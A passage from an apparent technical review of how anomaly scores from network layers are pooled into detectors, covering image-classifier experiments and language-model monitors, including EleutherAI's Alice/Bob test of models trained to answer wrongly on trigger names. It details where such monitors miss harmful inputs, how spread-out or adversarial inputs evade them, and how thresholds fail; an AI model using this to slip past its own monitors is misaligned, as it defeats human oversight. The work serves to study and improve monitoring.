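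It is less clear that the Benjamini–Hochberg limits account for these results. Magesh and colleagues also ran a Bonferroni version on the same scores. The Benjamini–Hochberg version won 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied the other two, but it never led by more than 3.5 percentage points. Their "naive averaging" baseline did much worse, with 81% against 97% in one case. However, that baseline is a majority vote, which raises the alarm only if at least half the scores cross their thresholds, so its results reveal little about how well taking the mean of the scores would work.

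Their tables contain a better test of the mean, because they report the Gram scores pooled both by sum and by Benjamini–Hochberg limits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on house numbers, the two methods came within about 3 points of each other. For a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the sum detected between 72% and 83% of foreign images and the Benjamini–Hochberg limits between 54% and 74%. The sum detected more on all four foreign sets, by 8 to 29 points. Theory predicts this pattern for a diffuse signal, though it appeared in only one network.

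Adding scores can also reduce detection. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram scores alone detected 78% of the house numbers under the Benjamini–Hochberg limits, but adding the Mahalanobis distances lowered this to 71%.

### Flagging inputs in a batch

In the second use, each input has one p-value, computed from its pooled score, and the procedure flags whole inputs. The FDR is then the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

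Limiting the ordinary false-alarm rate does not control this share. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. If each alarm comes with a list of flagged components, 99% of those lists contain only noise. To reduce the false share to 10% and still catch 90 harmful inputs, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

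The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a suitable threshold even when the number of harmful inputs is unknown. Suppose clean pooled scores are normal and harmful inputs shift them by 3.61 standard deviations, which gives 90% detection at a 1% false alarm rate. With 100 harmful inputs in a million and q = 10%, the procedure flags inputs with p-values below about 0.0000017. It catches about 15 of the harmful inputs and raises one or two false alarms. If 10,000 of the million inputs were harmful, the cut-off would rise to about 0.0007 and the procedure would catch 67% of them.

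FDR control may not be what a safety team wants, because the FDR measures the expected share of reviews that are wasted and doesn't account for missed harm. If reviews take little effort and the harm is serious, 10,089 alarms that include 90 harmful inputs are better than 17 alarms that include 15.

Detecting rare harm also requires a lot of clean data. Getting a conformal p-value as low as 0.0000017 takes about 600,000 clean examples. With 100,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001, and the procedure can flag inputs at that level only if at least about 100 of them reach it. In the example, roughly 36 would, so the procedure would usually flag nothing.

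### One calibration set for many inputs

P-values for different inputs are dependent when the operator ranks all the inputs against the same clean scores. When those scores happen to be low, every new p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that this is a positive kind of dependence under which Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR. If the clean inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration set, the FDR is at most q times the share of clean inputs in the batch.

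This guarantee, too, holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues tested how much the FDR varies between sets, using credit card fraud data and a target of 20%. The average FDR was 19.1%, but in the worst tenth of sets it was at least 22.8%. Their adjusted p-values, which allow for an unlucky set, reduced the 22.8% to 20.2% but also reduced the detection rate from 68% to 61%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the same adjustment reduced detection from 42% to 10%. Outliers made up 10% of each test batch, a thousand times the share in the million-input example, so a monitor for rare harm would probably detect much less.

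The shared calibration set is a bigger problem for Fisher's rule. Here the rule pools the p-values of many inputs to test whether a batch contains anything harmful, which could help against an attacker who spreads an attack over many mildly suspicious requests. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, the shared scores multiply the variance of Fisher's sum by four, which raises the average false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test to the 20.5% given earlier. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is 72% or more. Bates and colleagues give a correction that restores the average rate to 5%. Small batches hardly need it. For ten inputs and 1,000 clean examples, their formula gives an uncorrected rate of about 5.1%.

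In the simulations with batches of ten, half the inputs in each contaminated batch were outliers. Fisher's rule detected nearly all of these batches and Simes's rule detected none. The signal was spread over several inputs, and no p-value could go below about 0.001, so there was no extreme value for Simes's rule to detect.

### Alarms in a stream

The batch procedure needs all the p-values before it can flag anything, but a monitor that blocks harmful answers must decide on each input as it arrives. Online procedures handle this by spending the error budget gradually. One simple rule, known as LOND, starts with weights γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1. It raises the alarm on input t if

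pₜ ≤ q·γₜ·(D + 1)

where D is the number of alarms so far. Each alarm loosens the limit for later inputs.

In the proof, a false alarm on input t adds 1/R to the final false share, where R, the final number of alarms, is at least D + 1. If pₜ is valid whatever happened earlier, the probability of that false alarm is at most q·γₜ·(D + 1). Its expected contribution is therefore at most q·γₜ, and these contributions add up to at most q.

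Deciding immediately reduces the number of detections. With equal weights over the million inputs and q = 10%, the limit starts at 0.0000001, and the rule catches about 9 of the 100 harmful inputs, compared with 15 for the batch procedure.

A shared calibration set also breaks the proof's assumption, because a run of alarms is a sign that the clean scores were too low. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues fix this, since with high probability they are valid for the particular calibration set. But at 90% confidence, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/n to about 4.6/n, where n is the number of clean examples. To reach the starting limit of 0.0000001, the operator would need about 46 million clean examples. For harm this rare, a fixed threshold followed by a second check on each alarm is more realistic.

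## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers first compared pooling rules in image classifiers. The usual task was to detect pictures from outside the training distribution. These are easy to collect, so a single experiment can test many combinations of rules.

### Eight ways to pool a network

Haroush and colleagues reduce a network's response to a picture to one p-value in three steps. Each channel outputs a grid of values, one for each position in the picture. First, they replace the grid with its maximum or mean, and get a p-value for the channel by ranking that number among those the same channel gave for training pictures of the class the network predicts. Second, they combine the p-values of all the channels in a layer, using either Fisher's or Simes's rule, and convert the result into a p-value for the layer. This conversion is optional with Simes's rule, because its result already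 behaves like a p-value. Third, they combine the layers' p-values, again with Fisher's or Simes's rule, and a final ranking gives the p-value for the picture.

Two options at each step make eight detectors. The test used six networks, one ResNet-34 and one DenseNet for each of the training sets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Each network was tested on three foreign sets, which makes 18 comparisons. The table gives each detector's average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate and its standard deviation over the comparisons.

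| Over positions | Over channels | Over layers | Detection rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Simes | Fisher | 96.4% | 4.7 |
| Maximum | Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 4.9 |
| Maximum | Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 5.9 |
| Mean | Simes | Fisher | 91.1% | 8.6 |
| Maximum | Fisher | Simes | 90.1% | 10.7 |
| Mean | Fisher | Fisher | 89.8% | 8.8 |
| Mean | Simes | Simes | 87.9% | 9.5 |
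| Mean | Fisher | Simes | 80.1% | 14.3 |

The choice of rule for positions matters most, since using the maximum instead of the mean adds between 5 and 10 points whatever the other two rules are. In all four pairings of the other rules, Fisher's rule does better than Simes's over layers, by 1.1 to 9.7 points, and worse over channels, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. Haroush and colleagues call the best combination Max-Simes-Fisher, or MaSF. Swapping its rules for channels and layers lowers its result from 96.4% to 90.1%.

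MaSF also did better than the earlier methods in the test. The closest, the Gram method, caught 94.9%. The simplest baseline, which uses the network's confidence in its top class, caught 46.7%.

The 64.7% for the best single layer comes from a test of only three places, all at the end of the network. Haroush and colleagues' result shows that the last layers are not enough on this benchmark, but a middle layer might have done better, so we can't conclude that pooling beats every single layer.

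To keep their results comparable with earlier work, they computed all the p-values from the networks' training pictures, which breaks the statistical guarantee. They then repeated 12 of the comparisons using held-out pictures for the final ranking. MaSF averaged 98.1% on those 12, the same as before.

### Is the evidence sparse across channels?

Haroush and colleagues infer from the table that signs of abnormality seem to be spread across the network's layers, because Fisher's rule works best for combining layers. Within a layer, they infer that the signs are either confined to a few channels or present in channels so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum becomes uninformative, because Simes's rule works best for combining channels.

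The first half of this is plausible, because each layer computes its output from the one before. The second half is harder to accept, partly because the advantage is so small. Switching the channel rule from Fisher's to Simes's adds 1.1 points when the maximum is used over positions and Fisher's rule over layers. The gain is consistent, though, as Simes's rule did better in ten of the 12 repeated comparisons and tied in one.

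A subsampling experiment by Haroush and colleagues counts against sparsity. They kept a random subset of each layer's channels and averaged the results over five random choices. MaSF caught 96.1% with half the channels, 95.2% with a tenth, and 94.5% with a twentieth. If only five channels in each layer carried the signal, keeping a tenth would leave at least one of them in about 41% of layers, and keeping a twentieth would do so in about 23%. Fisher's rule could still add up what remained, so the result doesn't rule out sparsity, but sparsity would probably have caused a much larger drop. Haroush and colleagues conclude that "the OOD signal is present across all channels" (OOD stands for out of distribution, meaning foreign), which is hard to reconcile with their earlier remark.

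The shortage of clean data makes strict sparsity even less likely. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so no channel can have a p-value below about 0.002. In a layer with 512 channels, the widest in a ResNet-34, Simes's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by 512, so a single channel, however extreme, gives a value of about 1, which is no evidence. At least 21 channels must reach the minimum to bring the layer's value down to 0.05. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF still caught between 90% and 98% of the foreign pictures. The evidence must have come from dozens of channels at once in the wide layers, or from narrower layers, where the rule multiplies a single channel's p-value by a smaller number.

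Correlation between channels is a better explanation, but it is incomplete. Simes's rule is better than a sum with the right threshold only if some channels also react much more strongly than others.

Another of their experiments roughly tests how much ignoring the correlation between channels hurts detection. They replaced the channel rule with a Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for correlation, and kept the mean over positions and Fisher's rule over layers. This averaged 92.6% on the 12 comparisons where the clean pictures came from CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The repeated runs averaged 92.6% with Simes's rule over channels and 91.9% with Fisher's. Correcting for correlation therefore gained less than a point, although errors in the estimated covariance may have hidden some of the benefit.

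These results best fit the explanation that a foreign picture affects many channels, but very unevenly. A random tenth of the channels would then usually include some that react strongly, and Simes's rule would detect them. The signal across channels would be neither sparse nor diffuse in the textbook sense, which would explain why the two rules perform so similarly.

The Mahalanobis version can also fail badly when the covariance is poorly estimated. With a separate covariance for each class, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected none of the foreign pictures in any of the three sets, because 500 pictures per class are too few to estimate the covariance of up to 512 channels. Keeping a random quarter of the channels raised detection to between 42% and 83%.

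An experiment on the Gram method shows how much scale matters in a sum. Haroush and colleagues built a simplified version that added up the channels' values directly, and it caught 54.6% of foreign pictures on average. They then counted any value between its channel's 5th and 95th percentiles as zero and measured any value outside that range relative to the percentile it had passed. Detection rose to 89.3%. They credit the rescaling, but the change also removes the ordinary variation of the unaffected channels, which usually hides a signal in a sum.

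### Correlated layers and similar pictures

MaSF averaged 95.2% on DenseNet, compared with 97.7% on ResNet. Each DenseNet layer passes on the outputs of earlier layers along with its own new features. Haroush and colleagues found that correlations between layers persist over long distances in DenseNet but fade quickly in ResNet-34. They suggest that the long-range correlations make Fisher's sum more variable and so weaken the detector.

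The explanation agrees with the theory, but the remedy they tried gives it little support. They grouped layers with low correlations to one another, then applied Fisher's rule within each group and Simes's rule across the groups. This reduced the variance as intended but improved the results only marginally. Dadalto and colleagues criticise the method for not accounting for correlation between the tests. That criticism applies to its detection power, but not to its false-alarm rate, which the final ranking sets.

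MaSF has a much larger weakness when the foreign pictures resemble the clean ones, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain similar photographs of different objects. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF caught 5.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate, hardly better than raising the alarm at random. Using the network's own confidence as the alarm caught 17.6%. The early layers detect edges and textures, which the two collections share, so most of the terms in Fisher's sum were noise.

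Giving the final layer more weight helped in some of these cases. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, raising that layer's share of the weight from 5% to 25% increased detection from 23.7% to 40.9%, but the average on the original benchmark fell from 96.7% to 94.2%. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, no weighting raised detection of CIFAR-10 pictures above 7%.

At a weight of 50%, detection on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 dropped to exactly zero for all three of the original foreign sets. The final layer has 100 channels, and with 500 clean pictures per class its p-values were too coarse. Clean and foreign pictures both received the lowest possible value, so no threshold could separate them at a 5% false-alarm rate. The AUROC was still between 0.86 and 0.90, which on its own would have suggested a fairly good detector.

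### Five rules on the same detectors

Li and colleagues ran the next direct comparison in 2024, of five rules for combining layers: Benjamini–Hochberg (in effect Simes's rule), adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg, Benjamini–Yekutieli, Fisher and Cauchy. The adaptive version first estimates how many layers carry no signal and loosens its thresholds if that number is small.

They applied the rules to several kinds of component score. One was the distance from a picture's activations to its 50th-nearest neighbour among clean pictures, measured at different layers of a ResNet-18. Another was an energy score, computed from the raw outputs of each classifier in MSDNet, a network with five classifiers at increasing depths. Their paper reports the share of foreign pictures that each rule misses when it accepts about 95% of clean ones. The table converts these shares to detection rates at a 5% false-alarm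 rate, averaged over the foreign sets.

| Rule | Neighbour distance, CIFAR-10 | Neighbour distance, CIFAR-100 | Energy, CIFAR-10 | Energy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 32.2% | 68.0% | 40.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 89.3% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg | 89.7% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 89.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 41.6% |
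| Fisher | 92.5% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 49.2% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% | 48.1% |

Fisher's rule has the highest average in every column, and it was also the best on two other scores tested on MSDNet. This agrees with what Haroush and colleagues found for layers, using different networks and scores, and it is the best-supported result in this literature. Fisher's lead over the Cauchy rule is only about one point on the energy scores, but nearly seven on the neighbour distances for CIFAR-100.

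The low figures for Benjamini–Yekutieli in the energy columns are probably an error or a side effect of how the scores were computed. The rule multiplies every Benjamini–Hochberg value by the same constant, so it ranks the inputs in the same order and should catch the same pictures at the same false-alarm rate. The two rules agree to within 0.2 points on the neighbour distances. In the CIFAR-10 results for MSDNet, the Benjamini–Yekutieli rows for two of the scores are identical.

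Pooling did not improve detection of every kind of out-of-distribution image. With the energy score on CIFAR-10, the last classifier alone caught 65.9% of house-number images, while Fisher's rule caught 60.0%. Fisher's rule was also about three points worse on a collection of textures. Pooling did worse on the same two sets with both of the other scores tested on MSDNet, but larger gains on the remaining sets made up for these losses in the average.

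Choosing the rule by AUROC, rather than by the share of foreign pictures caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, would have changed the choice in one case. For neighbour distances on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.978 for the Cauchy rule and 0.969 for Fisher's, although Fisher's rule caught more pictures in all five foreign sets. Benjamini–Hochberg had an AUROC of 0.845, well below the 0.958 of the last layer alone, but caught 13 percentage points more of the foreign pictures than that layer did.

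### Averaged p-values and combined tests

Dziedzic and colleagues average p-values across layers in p-DkNN, but there a low p-value is evidence that the picture belongs to a class. At each layer, they find the picture's nearest neighbours among held-out clean pictures and test whether one class is closer than the others. The system abstains unless the average p-value is low enough, so a single layer where no class is clearly closer can be enough to make it reject a picture.

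This makes p-DkNN prone to rejecting ordinary inputs. A strict version rejected 10% of clean handwritten digits, although the classifier labels about 99% of such digits correctly. Dziedzic and colleagues loosened it by giving more weight to later layers. They then adjusted it and two alternatives to accept about the same share of clean images, and tested all three on eight foreign datasets. The version with averaged p-values did best on three, the network's own confidence on three, and an earlier nearest-neighbour method on two. The methods also differ in how they score each layer, so these results provide little evidence about averaging as a pooling rule.

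Fisher's rule can also combine different tests of a whole network. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) does this for generative models, which learn to produce pictures and can estimate how probable a picture is. One test checks whether that probability is typical of the clean data. The other measures how strongly the picture would push the model's parameters to change. The two tests were nearly uncorrelated on clean data, so the textbook form of Fisher's rule fitted well.

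On one model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the two tests had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.88 separately and 0.94 combined. On another model the first test was no better than chance, at 0.48, and combining it with the second lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86. Over ten pairings of a model with a clearly different foreign set, the combination beat the better of its two tests six times. An operator who knew which test to trust would often do better with that one alone, but the tests are combined because nobody knows this in advance. When Bergamin and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the foreign set for models trained on CIFAR-10, the combination's AUROC stayed below 0.60 on every model.

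### Joint models and chosen layers

Several later detectors model the layers together or average over a chosen few. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) measures the gradient's size at each layer of an image generator. (The Fisher information in the title is a different idea from Fisher's rule.) Adjacent layers were strongly correlated, but the correlation faded quickly with distance. The method fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's score and multiplies the densities. This did slightly better than Fisher's rule on every dataset, perhaps because it handles correlated neighbours better, but this is a guess because the method still treats the layers as independent.

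*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) averages confidence scores over a subset of layers, such as the first, second and twelfth. It argues that the average separates clean from foreign inputs better than any single layer does, as long as the scores are not perfectly correlated and vary more on foreign inputs. The choice of layers matters a lot, because averaging dilutes a signal found in only one layer. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) takes a weighted average across layers.

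*MM++* (2026) goes furthest in dealing with correlation. It rescales the activations of each selected layer to the same length, joins them into one long vector, and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. The covariance includes how features in different layers vary together, so the layers need no separate weights. But the covariance matrix can be large, with about 2.1 million distinct entries for four layers of 512 features each. All classes share one covariance, so every training picture contributes to the estimate, but detection can still fail when clean data runs short, as the zero detection rates on CIFAR-100 show.

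### From foreign pictures to harmful prompts

The results on similar pictures are probably a better guide to how MaSF would perform on language models than the headline 96.4%. A request for help with a crime can have the same vocabulary, grammar and format as a harmless request and differ only in what the user is asking for. The pictures in CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 differ in a similar way, and MaSF was close to useless at telling them apart.

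The benchmark may also reward sensitivity to superficial features. Twelve of its 18 comparisons use pictures shrunk to fit the network's input. Haroush and colleagues also tested cropped pictures from the same collections. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, MaSF caught 98.2% of the shrunken pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 59.9% of the cropped ones. A crop shows different content from a whole scene, so image processing may not account for the entire gap. Still, a detector that depends so much on how the pictures were prepared is not responding only to their meaning. The equivalent in a language model would be a monitor that reacts to unusual formatting.

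The advantage of using Fisher's rule to combine layers could shrink or disappear for the same reason. An odd texture disturbs a network from its first layer onward, so many layers add evidence to the sum. Harmful intent may become detectable only after the model has combined the meanings of many words, and earlier layers would add noise. The spread of evidence over layers has to be measured again for each kind of harm.

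Image classifiers also have the advantage of assigning each input to a class, so Haroush and colleagues can compare a picture of a ship only with other ships. A language model's clean traffic has no such classes. A single clean distribution that covers poems, computer code and legal questions is much broader, so an input needs a more extreme score to stand out.

Most of these foreign pictures came from ordinary collections and were not designed to evade a detector. Dziedzic and colleagues also tested pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. With a standard attack on house numbers, p-DkNN accepted 92.9% of the altered pictures, compared with 36% to 38% of ordinary foreign ones.

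## Experiments on language models without labelled harm

An operator with only clean data can fit an anomaly detector to each layer, but has to combine the detectors' outputs without knowing which layers will respond to harm.

### Alice and Bob

The most detailed test comes from Johnston and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names. If it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names, the models learned to follow a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The tasks included arithmetic, questions about cities and science, judging the sentiment of a text, and language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another).

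The detectors learned from a trusted set containing the easiest quarter of the questions and only four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice prompts from Bob prompts on the hardest quarter, where all the names were new. In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by detecting its absence. Using more names made most of the tasks harder.

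Johnston and colleagues scored each layer's activations separately and then pooled the scores. In the table, the first number in each pair is the average AUROC of the single layers, which is what an operator could expect from picking a layer at random. The second number is the AUROC after pooling. The Mahalanobis figures for Mistral come from an earlier EleutherAI blog post because the paper gives no pooled figures for that detector.

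| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, layer 10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.855 → 0.999 | 0.900 → 1.000 | 0.925 → 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.889 → 0.999 | 0.908 → 1.000 | 0.907 → 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.848 → 0.993 | 0.869 → 1.000 | 0.936 → 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Modular addition | 0.864 → 0.999 | 0.885 → 1.000 | 0.867 → 0.964 | 1.000 |
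| Squaring | – | – | 0.930 → 1.000 | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.864 → 0.987 | 0.635 → 1.000 | 0.504 → 0.491 | 0.621 |
| Hemispheres | 0.732 → 0.846 | 0.821 → 0.988 | 0.513 → 0.517 | 0.616 |
| Sentiment | 0.619 → 0.658 | 0.607 → 0.687 | 0.532 → 0.541 | 0.503 |
| Science questions | 0.547 → 0.619 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.419 → 0.365 | 0.517 |
| Language inference | 0.522 → 0.513 | 0.546 → 0.568 | 0.525 → 0.532 | 0.531 |

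Johnston and colleagues write that they "aggregated" the scores across layers, but they don't name the rule. A plain mean seems likely, because EleutherAI's blog post describes combining scores from different kinds of features by averaging. Averaging raw scores would cause fewer problems here than usual, because the local outlier factor is close to 1 for ordinary inputs in any layer and the Mahalanobis distance already corrects for how much each layer's activations vary. But without knowing the rule, we can't use these results to compare means with maxima or Fisher's rule.

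The rise from 0.855 to 0.999 on addition also makes pooling look more powerful than it probably was. If every layer had an AUROC of 0.855 and normally distributed scores, their average would have to be equivalent to eight or nine independent layers to reach 0.999. In the crude model of the residual stream, 32 layers are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. More likely, some layers separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly and others hardly at all. In the paper's run, layer 25 of Mistral alone reached 1.000 on addition with the Mahalanobis distance. Pooling helped by removing the need to know which layer to read.

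A high AUROC doesn't show that the detector picked up the faulty rule, either. Mistral never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on modular addition, yet the pooled scores separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector for Mistral also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.866 on average) as on questions where they differ (0.856). The detectors seem to respond to the kind of name in the prompt, or to a change of mode it causes, whether or not the answer is wrong.

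### Why the best layer is an unfair rival

On Llama, reading layer 10 alone gives a higher average AUROC over the ten tasks (0.769) than pooling does (0.741). A random layer would average 0.706. EleutherAI chose layer 10 by computing the AUROC of all 32 layers on the test prompts and taking the one with the highest average across tasks. Computing AUROC requires knowing which prompts are Bob's, so an operator with only clean data can't choose a layer this way.

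The best of many layers can also score well by luck. Suppose all 32 layers are useless and their errors are independent. With 100 normal and 100 anomalous test inputs, the AUROC of each layer will typically be within about 0.04 of 0.5, but the highest of the 32 will average about 0.58. Correlation between layers reduces this effect, and so does choosing one layer for all the tasks, as EleutherAI did, rather than a separate layer for each.

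On Mistral, both pooled detectors in the table had a higher average AUROC than any single layer, even the one EleutherAI would have picked using the labels.

### Signals that pooling misses or hides

Pooling barely changed the results for Llama outside arithmetic. On language inference, it raised the AUROC from 0.525 to 0.532 with the Mahalanobis distance. With the local outlier factor, the AUROC was 0.558 both before and after pooling. But that detector's before and after figures are identical on all ten tasks, so they probably come from a single calculation and can't be used to judge the effect of pooling.

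On language inference, hemispheres and science questions, Llama had not learned to treat Bob differently, so the detectors had no real anomaly to find. If Bob prompts don't shift the scores of any layer, they don't shift the mean across layers either.

The results for city populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on these tasks, yet the pooled Mahalanobis score was close to chance on both. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI measured how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were in each layer, relative to the total variation. This separation was a good predictor of detection performance, and it was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the squared distance between the averages was less than 1% of the total variance. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop "practically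 important anomalous behaviour" that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

Averaging also strengthens a signal that points the wrong way. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Bob's wrong answers to hard questions were therefore nearly always "true", as in the trusted set, which may have made Bob look more normal than Alice. On questions where Alice and Bob gave different answers, pooling the local outlier factor on Mistral lowered the AUROC from 0.398 to 0.296, further below chance.

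Pooling sometimes lost a signal that a single layer had. EleutherAI also tried scores based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if an attention head's output were different. For one version on Mistral's subtraction task, the AUROC was 0.824 for the average layer and 0.991 for layer 28, but 0.505 for the pooled score. For another version on Llama's sentiment task, it was 0.809 for layer 31 and 0.322 for the pooled score. EleutherAI doesn't give a reason, but a few layers with very large, uninformative scores could have dominated the pooled score.

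A related test gives better evidence of a scale problem. EleutherAI averaged the activation and attribution scores on Mistral, and on seven of nine tasks the average had an AUROC within about 0.03 of attribution alone. On city populations, the average reached only 0.939, although activations alone reached 1.000. These results would be expected if the attribution scores were much larger than the activation scores and so dominated the average. Standardising both scores on clean data before averaging them would have been an easy check.

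Changing the component score sometimes helped far more than pooling did. On language inference with Mistral, pooling the local outlier factor of the activations gave 0.513. The same detector applied to attribution scores gave 0.825 for the average layer and 0.957 after pooling. But attribution scores did worse on several other tasks, and an operator without labels cannot know which score suits a new kind of harm.

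EleutherAI also tried joining the features of all layers into one long vector and scoring that. In three comparisons on Mistral, this did slightly worse than scoring each layer and pooling the results. The largest gap was 0.755 against 0.805, for attribution features with the Mahalanobis distance. Using a longer vector means estimating many more covariances from the same clean data, which may explain the worse results.

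All these results are AUROCs, which don't measure how well an alarm threshold chosen on the trusted questions would work on the test questions. The trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard, and EleutherAI's plots for city populations show that normal prompts from the two sets have visibly different activations in the middle of the network. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the easy questions could therefore give many more on the hard ones, even for a detector with an AUROC of 1.000.

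### Scoring a whole batch

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that detectors given the whole test set without labels, along with the trusted set, did better than detectors that scored each input alone. The best of these uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives high scores to inputs that lie far out along the directions in which the test batch varies more.

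On Mistral, this raised the average AUROC over nine tasks to 0.936, from 0.871 for the best detector that scored inputs alone. Most of the gain came from two hard tasks, sentiment (0.687 to 0.975) and language inference (0.568 to 0.814). On Llama the improvement was smaller, from 0.762 to 0.791.

The batch helps because all the Bob prompts are unusual in the same way. One prompt that is slightly off in some direction looks like noise, but hundreds that are off in the same direction increase the batch's variance in that direction. The size of the increase depends on how common the anomalous prompts are. If a share s of the batch shifts by two standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + 4s(1 − s). It doubles if half the prompts are anomalous, but if one in 10,000 is, it rises by 0.0004, which is too small for any detector to pick up.

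Johnston and colleagues point out that anomalies are not rare in their data, whereas an earlier team designed the method for a setting where anomalies are rare. Batch scoring therefore looks more useful for reviewing stored conversations after a suspected attack than for monitoring ordinary traffic. It also comes too late to block the first harmful answer.

### Treating the layer scores as data

Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, tested a wider range of pooling methods on smaller models. The models were text classifiers with between 2 and 150 classes, built on BERT and its relatives. The task was to spot texts from outside the clean dataset, and the benchmark had more than 180 pairs of clean and outside datasets in four languages.

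Some of the pooling methods are simple, such as the mean or median of the layer scores. Others treat each input's list of layer scores as a new data point and run a second anomaly detector on it, fitted to the lists from the clean training texts. One such detector is the isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, since unusual points need fewer.

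A second detector can catch patterns across layers that no single layer shows and that a mean or maximum would miss. Suppose two neighbouring layers have standardised clean scores with a correlation of 0.95. An input that scores +1 in one layer and −1 in the other looks ordinary in each, and its mean score is 0. But the two scores normally move together, so a difference of 2 is more than six standard deviations from the average difference on clean inputs.

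The table gives average AUROCs for three ways of scoring each layer. Cosine similarity compares an input with its closest match in the training data. Data depth measures how central a point is among clean points.

| Pooling method | Mahalanobis in each layer | Cosine similarity in each layer | Data depth in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
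| Median | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Data depth | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

The isolation forest is the safest choice, since it beat the last layer and the mean with all three scores. Its overall average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.84 for both the mean and the last layer. The difference is larger at a practical threshold. To catch 95% of the foreign texts, the isolation forest had to flag 21% of the clean ones, while the mean had to flag 43%. Both rates are far too high for a live alarm.

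The mean did especially badly with the Mahalanobis distance, scoring 0.18 lower than the last layer alone. Darrin and colleagues averaged the raw distances, so differences in scale between layers may partly explain this. Their main results don't include a mean of standardised scores or a p-value rule such as Fisher's, so we can't tell how much of the isolation forest's lead comes from detecting patterns across layers and how much comes from learning what is normal for each layer.

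They also compared their methods with an oracle that knows the best layer for each foreign dataset. Their best combination, cosine similarity in each layer followed by data depth across layers, beat the oracle, while the last layer and the earlier methods scored well below it. In the abstract, they claim only that their methods are "comparable" to the oracle. They plot the differences without giving numbers. The average AUROC was already 0.99, which left little room for improvement.

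But this combination also had an advantage, because it was the best of 15 pairings of a layer score with a second detector, and identifying it required the foreign texts. Data depth across layers scored 0.81 when the layer scores were Mahalanobis distances. An operator choosing a pairing without labels might well have picked that one and done worse than with the last layer. As with the image classifiers, foreign datasets are also easier to detect than harmful requests.

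### Hallucinations and a false-alarm guarantee

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapted a detector that Magesh and colleagues had built for image classifiers. The new version detects hallucinations in language models, meaning confident answers that are wrong or meaningless. For each question, they sample 20 answers and compute four scores, each of which measures disagreement among the answers in a different way. They don't use hidden layers because reading them can take a lot of computation and many commercial models don't give access to them.

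The pooling rule is the same as before, and the clean data are questions that the model answers correctly. With a large enough calibration set, the false-alarm rate again has a high chance of staying at or below the target.

The experiments don't test this guarantee. The main runs used 1,000 calibration questions, too few for the theorem, and Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adjusted the limits by hand to get a false-alarm rate of 10%. With the limits tuned this way, the method is Simes's rule. It also needs reference answers as well as unlabelled traffic. To find out which questions the model answers correctly, they kept a question if at least 18 of the model's 20 answers were close enough in wording to the reference answers.

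The table gives detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate, averaged over four language models. CoQA and TriviaQA are question datasets. The last column mixes the two and uses 3,000 calibration questions.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Mixed |
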